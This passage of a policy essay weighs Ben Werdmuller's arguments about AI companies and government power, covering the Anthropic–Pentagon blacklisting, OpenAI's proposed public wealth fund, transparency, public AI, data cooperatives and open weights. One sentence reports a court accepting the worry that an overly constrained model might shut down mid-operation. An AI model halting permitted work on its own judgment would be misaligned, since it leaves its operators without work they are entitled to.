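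Werdmuller worried in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* about censorship, as well as the free advertising that scarcity brings. An authoritarian government might see some true answers as a threat, and delaying a model's release would give it time to have them changed.

He infers this risk from the opportunity and the administration's character, and doesn't show that anyone acted on it. Werdmuller writes that "there is nothing to say they aren't" doing it, which leaves the accused to prove a negative. He has some grounds for suspicion, because in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Officials clearly cared about the models' output, but the order covered only the government's own purchases, not the answers ChatGPT gives everyone else.

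The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a testing center in the Commerce Department examined the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios mentioned no request to change the model's answers. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, citing a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing.

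That denial is itself a little worrying. OpenAI complied even though it had said a staggered release wasn't its preferred approach. If the government can hold back a product just by asking, the company has no decision to challenge in court and the public has no rules to read. Werdmuller could have made a strong case from this alone.

### What happened when Anthropic refused

Anthropic had already found out what could happen to a company that refused. It was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a $200 million contract. It didn't allow the Pentagon to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful use". Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, by a columnist whose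 fiancé works at Anthropic, explains that almost no federal law governs military AI, so a promise to stay within the law rules out very little.

When Anthropic held out, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign firms. Meanwhile, the military used Anthropic's AI in a major operation in the Middle East, as WBUR (2026) pointed out when it asked whether the company was a threat.

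This episode suggests that AI vendors and the Trump administration are not a single bloc. Hegseth derided Anthropic's restrictions as "woke". But Google, OpenAI and xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI made a deal for classified work within hours of Trump's order.

Anthropic wasn't objecting to military work in general. In its statement on the dispute, it said that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI is too unreliable to run them. It offered to help the Pentagon improve that reliability, and it had been a Palantir partner since 2024.

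In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that commerce explains most of this. They say the leading models are now so alike that reputation matters a great deal, and that looking principled may have been worth more to Anthropic than the lost contracts. They call its stance "primarily posturing" and see the dispute as ordinary bargaining between a buyer and a seller, except for the government's "vindictive threats".

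That exception is very large, because buyers don't normally try to stop others from dealing with a seller who turns them down. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, which would make this expensive branding, though its revenue kept growing fast.

The courts have split over whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. Hegseth had issued designations against the company under two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation, and Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that the penalties rested "principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority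 rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

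### Ideology, money or a series of deals?

The AI industry's election spending looks more like a fight over regulation than a sign of shared ideology with the right. If shared ideology were behind it, the money should go mostly to Republicans. Platformer reported that by late February 2026, super PACs on both sides of the regulation fight had raised $265 million for the midterms, with opponents of regulation raising far more than supporters. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates.)

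The best known of them, Leading the Future, has backing from Andreessen's firm and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports candidates of both parties who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump. The donation may reflect conviction, but a company that depends on the president's goodwill might also want one of its leaders to make it. Sam Altman's proposal to give 5 percent of OpenAI to a public fund raises the same suspicion that the company is seeking the president's goodwill.

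Commercial interest explains this pattern better than fascism does. The money can still do harm, because a company that pays for access to whoever holds power will also pay an authoritarian. That may be enough to justify Werdmuller's concern. Palantir is the hardest case to classify, because Karp would argue for the same purchases whether he was motivated by politics or sales.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly asked Congress to regulate the leading AI companies, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says his proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. His November plan included mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, who still advises him, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would suit itself,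 as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

In October, Sacks had attacked an earlier bill, which he said Anthropic had written, covering any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. He would rather let people sue over harmful products than require government approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Sacks also has a stake in the issue because he invests in technology companies.

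Sacks and Werdmuller both suspect that AI vendors talk about danger because it helps their business, and both say they are worried about a few big companies shutting everyone else out. They disagree about the remedy. Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Werdmuller wrote in July that if the industry can't succeed without damaging working communities, "then it must not be allowed to".

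## What would he put in place of AI controlled by a few companies?

Werdmuller wrote that line in a July 2026 post rejecting OpenAI's proposal to share its profits with the public, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success. It's a bad bargain*. The post comments on a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had suggested putting 5 percent of the company into a public wealth fund, which would pay dividends to the government and to citizens. Altman wanted the other leading vendors to contribute too. The talks were at a very early stage, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

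### Why he doesn't want a share of the profits

Werdmuller thinks the fund would give everyone a reason to want AI vendors to make money. If their value fell, the government would be tempted to prop them up and might hesitate to regulate them strictly. He points out that the Trump administration supported Intel after taking a stake of about 10 percent. People who had lost their jobs to AI would have the strangest incentives, because their welfare would depend on the companies that had displaced them.

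He admits that governments don't always protect what they profit from. Britain collects a lot of tax on fossil fuels and still promoted electric cars, and cigarettes are both taxed and tightly controlled. But owning shares in an industry tempts a government to protect it more than taxing it does. Tax revenue drops only when sales fall, while shares lose value as soon as investors expect stricter rules.

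His claim that the dividends wouldn't replace wages is better supported. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to become trillion-dollar companies. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the fund would hold $50 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would distribute $2.5 billion, or about $7 for each of roughly 342 million US residents. If the participating vendors were worth $5 trillion in total, each resident would get about $37 a year. Even if all of OpenAI's $2.5 billion went to people who had lost their jobs, it would replace only about 42,000 salaries of $60,000.

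OpenAI also loses money, so the fund would probably have to sell shares every year to pay anyone. The proposal is modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Alaska can do that because its fund holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or over $100,000 each. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would come to less than $150 per person.

But these numbers weaken his other objection. Few voters would go easy on OpenAI for $7 a year, and $50 billion is only about 1 percent of what the federal government collects annually. The stake might still influence a president who wants to boast about it. Axios reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent since the government bought a stake.

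Werdmuller also asks why AI should come with a wealth fund when the personal computer and the iPhone didn't. He answers that people expect AI to take their jobs, and that if it does, they need "bigger, more structural safety nets", though he doesn't say which ones. If AI turns out to be less important, he thinks the offer of a fund is just advertising.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with voting shares and equal representation on their boards. On the same assumptions, a half stake in OpenAI would pay each resident about $73 a year. Werdmuller doesn't endorse this plan and mentions it mainly to show how small Altman's offer is. His worry about incentives applies even more to Sanders's plan, since the government would have ten times as much to lose. But the government could also block a harmful decision, which a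 5 percent shareholder normally can't.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier doubt the government would use its votes that way. They argue that Norway's oil investments have held back its climate policy, and that American public pension funds put returns ahead of the public interest. Norway is a mixed example, since nearly all the new cars sold there are electric. They would raise the money through taxes instead, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy data centers use. They would have governments influence how companies build AI by running a competing public model. A public model fits Werdmuller's reasoning better than either stake does.

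### Rules that vendors can't ignore

He asks for regulation instead of the stake. Later in July, the United Nations held a meeting on AI governance in Geneva, and Werdmuller wrote *Governance can prevent AI from being used to undermine democracy* in response to an article about it. He welcomed the meeting but was certain that no major vendor would follow its recommendations unless forced. An earlier UNESCO recommendation had barred AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, and he sarcastically congratulated the United States and China on complying with it.

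He wants countries that are valuable markets to put the rules into law and keep them when Washington applies pressure. He would ideally like the UN to sanction governments that secretly adjust AI systems for undemocratic ends too, but he concedes that its enforcement record isn't strong.

His plan therefore depends on a claim about bargaining power: "AI vendors need global markets more than global markets need AI." Chinese open-weight models support the claim, because a country that loses access to ChatGPT now has a decent substitute. But the claim holds much better for the European Union than for a small country, and even the EU has wavered. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The claim will also weaken if AI becomes as important to ordinary businesses as it already is to programmers, a possibility Werdmuller plays down.

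Strict rules could also protect the biggest vendors, because they can best afford lawyers. In a short post responding to that worry, Werdmuller asked for regulation that lets people create new AI startups "AND protects the public interest", but he didn't say how to do this. One way is to apply the heaviest duties only to companies with very large revenues or numbers of users. This would avoid David Sacks's complaint about limits based on computing power.

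### Could outsiders check a model?

The rule he cares about most is transparency. When the government was vetting new models, he demanded that vendors publish their whole training process. This would help researchers look for political slant, but it wouldn't reveal some of the easiest ways to create it. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation. Nobody had retrained the model, so its training data wouldn't have revealed the change.

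In the Geneva post he asks for "full transparency and auditability", which is a better standard because an auditor could also inspect the running service. A law could require this without making vendors give their training code to competitors.

Open weights offer a different kind of protection because they let other people change a model. Werdmuller has serious concerns that Chinese models reflect their government's views, and suggests asking them about Tiananmen Square. Early in 2025, Perplexity took the weights of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, retrained it to answer questions like that, and released its own version. Perplexity needed the right to change the model, but not access to DeepSeek's training data. OpenAI's customers can't retrain GPT-6.2 Astra and release their own version.

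### Public AI

Werdmuller wrote in the same July post that public AI, federated services and open research "have traction but need backing". Public AI means models, computing and institutions that are publicly accessible and governed in the public interest. Federated services, like Mastodon, are run by many independent operators. He says little about how any of this would work for AI, and most of the detail comes from others.

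In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) explain why releasing a model isn't enough. Somebody has to buy the chips that run it, adapt it to local needs, connect it to other tools and keep it online. Unlike ordinary open-source software, which costs almost nothing to copy and run, a large model costs money every time it answers. They want all of this work to be publicly funded and governed by public bodies such as universities and national laboratories.

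The most open models have been much less popular. In May 2025, people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about 6 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Allen Institute's fully open OLMo 2-7B had 29,000 downloads. Developers evidently put other things ahead of the openness Werdmuller wants.

Sanders and Schneier offer Apertus as a working example of public AI. Swiss universities and public researchers built it on a public supercomputer, using appropriately licensed data. Sanders and Schneier admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance, but they think public models could still push companies to behave better.

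A government could get a much stronger public service by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, since the best ones are close behind the closed models. But nobody outside the Chinese company could check how the model was trained. For now, a public service has to choose between the best open-weight model and one that outsiders can fully inspect. Werdmuller wants a model that is both strong and open to inspection, but he doesn't discuss this choice.

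Tan and colleagues take seriously the objection that public technology projects are slow and prone to capture by special interests, but reply that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. Hubble is an odd example, because it launched years late with a misshapen mirror. More importantly, none of these projects had to compete with companies that release better products every few months. A public body that hosts other people's models would have an easier job than one that tries to build equally good models itself.

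### Who sets the terms for data?

Werdmuller's remedy for unpaid work is the **data cooperative**, through which creators jointly control how their data is collected and used. In *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?*, he discusses a Rest of World article about communities that have tried something similar. Meesum Alam collected voice recordings in 39 at-risk languages in Pakistan. The communities let researchers and other noncommercial users have the data for free but required companies to negotiate, which Meta did.

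Charging for data normally favors the richest vendors. This arrangement partly avoids that by letting noncommercial developers use the data for free, although a small company would still have to pay. Werdmuller hopes OpenAI will either license such data or fall behind public-interest competitors that can use it.

Werdmuller acknowledges the main risk, which is that if communities restrict access to their data and the big vendors don't pay for it, their languages could be missing from the models everyone uses. He adds that communities often overestimate what their data is worth, and singles out news as an example. This limits how much cooperatives can do for the writers and artists he started with, because a model can easily do without a few thousand English-language blogs, while a few thousand hours of speech in a language with almost no recordings may be irreplaceable.

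The cooperatives are also rare. platform.coop's *Data Intermediaries* says that early supporters advised organizations that bargain over people's data to become cooperatives, but few founders followed the advice.

Two of Werdmuller's proposals are hard to combine. He wants public-interest developers to publish how they train their models, and communities to control who uses their data. A developer who published Alam's recordings along with a model would give them to every company that was supposed to pay for them. The developer could show the recordings only to auditors, but then the public would have to trust the auditors.

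### Software for one community at a time

Werdmuller's most detailed proposal concerns the software around AI models more than the models themselves. In *The community-first software era*, published in June 2026, he starts with the web forms that newsrooms use to find sources. A form might ask whether a reader's doctor has pushed a certain drug. He would replace it with a temporary online space where readers could discuss the question with journalists and each other. The newsroom would design the space for that subject and close it when the work was done.

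He would build these spaces on the AT Protocol, the standard behind Bluesky. Each reader's messages would stay in a personal data store, so the reader would keep them after the space closed. But the protocol was designed for public posts, and Werdmuller says private data is still "in the works". Readers would need that privacy before telling a reporter about something like their medication.

He also thinks these spaces "probably shouldn't be federated", because a conversation loses much of its meaning outside its setting. That's quite a change from 2014, when he wrote in a short post that "federation is the answer". Keeping the spaces unfederated makes sense for sensitive discussions, but it leaves the newsroom with most of the power. Although readers would own their words, the newsroom would decide who gets in and when everyone has to leave.

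Werdmuller's second idea in the essay is for organizations to write their values as short rules that software can read. One example, borrowed from the leadership coach Corey Ford, is "one consultative decision-maker per lane". A planning tool that followed this rule would give each area of work a single owner and let colleagues comment before the owner decided. Werdmuller wants to keep a tool made for a company in Menlo Park from determining how a newsroom in Alabama works. But he would have the organization's leaders write the rules, so employees could end up with software that enforces their boss's values instead of Silicon Valley's.

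Werdmuller would have experts build reliable parts that organizations connect like Duplo bricks, perhaps by describing what they want to an AI, instead of having AI write the software from scratch. He expects that nobody will know how to maintain homemade AI software, as happened with the Microsoft Access databases that spread through offices twenty years ago. Using ready-made parts could also reduce the AI vendors' power somewhat, because a newsroom that used Claude to assemble its software wouldn't necessarily need Claude to keep it running.

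### Where openness falls short

Werdmuller (2015) wrote that nobody could solve the problem of decentralizing the web "without figuring out where the money is coming from". He returned to this in June 2026 in *It's not enough to have better ideals*, which compares good values to vitamins and useful products to painkillers. People may like the idea of a vitamin, but someone in pain will look for a painkiller. He therefore considers "Twitter but decentralized" a poor pitch. He cites a survey by Tidelift, a company that helped pay open-source developers, which found that 60 percent of maintainers were unpaid. Larger companies employ many of the contributors who do get paid.

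Public AI looks like a vitamin by this standard. Most people who are happy with ChatGPT won't switch to Apertus just because its data was properly licensed. Public AI has a better chance where the commercial product causes a problem. According to Tan and colleagues, Sweden trained its own model, GPT-SW3, because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages. A newsroom that can't send confidential documents to a vendor's servers also has such a problem.

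Open-source software can also leave control and risk in one place. In May 2026, Werdmuller shared news of a ransomware attack on the cloud service of Canvas, which schools use to manage courses. Canvas's core software was open source, but that didn't protect students whose data was stored in the company's central service.

The same month, in a post on what communities owe each other, he recommended an essay by Laurens Hof, who writes about open social networks. Hof argues that believers in decentralization can explain why nobody should rule a network but not why its parts should stay together. Hof says the servers on Mastodon and similar networks are independent but have no obligations to each other, while almost nobody shares responsibility for the network around Bluesky. Werdmuller agreed that freedom for small groups has to come with solidarity between them.

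Tech Policy Press' *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* draws a bleaker lesson from the web: if an open internet couldn't resist political and economic capture, centralized AI has almost no chance. Werdmuller would probably agree that the open internet couldn't resist capture. In one short post he wrote that people need "more democracy" and that "Tech can only help organize." In another, he listed unions, welfare systems and representative governments among the things vital to building the future. By December 2026 he was writing that social problems "require social solutions".

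Alex Chalmers argues in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* that communities can't run AI by voluntary agreement, because they lack the money to pay for computing and the legal authority to enforce common standards and settle disputes over data. He is criticizing activists who want to move authority from companies and regulators to affected communities. Much of his criticism doesn't apply to Werdmuller, who wants binding law and public backing.

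Chalmers also asks who counts as the community, and how it can stop a few articulate people from taking over. Those questions do apply to Werdmuller. When Alam's Pakistani communities set terms for Meta, somebody had to speak for everyone who uses each language, including those who disagreed. Werdmuller says communities have the right to control their data "however they see fit", but that doesn't settle who decides.

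Chalmers would rely on existing institutions. A medical board could refuse to certify clinics that use AI tools its members consider unsafe, and an insurer could charge those clinics more. The labs would have to satisfy many bodies, so no single regulator would be worth capturing. Werdmuller could easily adopt this idea, since it spreads power without requiring anyone to build a rival to ChatGPT. But Chalmers admits it wouldn't change who makes the most powerful models.

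### Weights that nobody can recall

Werdmuller handles the objection about safety worst. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and carneross argues in *How Power Works* that nobody can monitor all the altered versions. If OpenAI finds criminals using its model to hack hospitals, it can close their accounts, but Moonshot can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Publishing the full training process, as Werdmuller wants, would give away even more.

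Werdmuller mostly avoids the problem of misuse by doubting the danger. In November 2026 he wrote that AI "isn't going to end civilization" and that claiming it will makes it seem more powerful than it is. But a model that can't end civilization could still help someone attack a hospital. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, so this risk isn't far off.

He had a better defense available. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), on the AI education site fast.ai, argued that if AI becomes powerful enough to be catastrophic, restricting it to a few could create a disastrous imbalance of power. That is very close to his own politics, but to use the argument he would have to take seriously the claims about AI's power that he usually dismisses as marketing.

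The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) proposes a compromise in which local organizations would run most AI and people could take their data elsewhere, but dangerous capabilities would be subject to tiered controls. Werdmuller could keep nearly everything he wants under this plan, including the data cooperatives and the temporary newsroom spaces, which don't need the most dangerous models. But he objected when the Trump administration judged which models were dangerous, so he would still have to decide whom he trusts to make that judgment.
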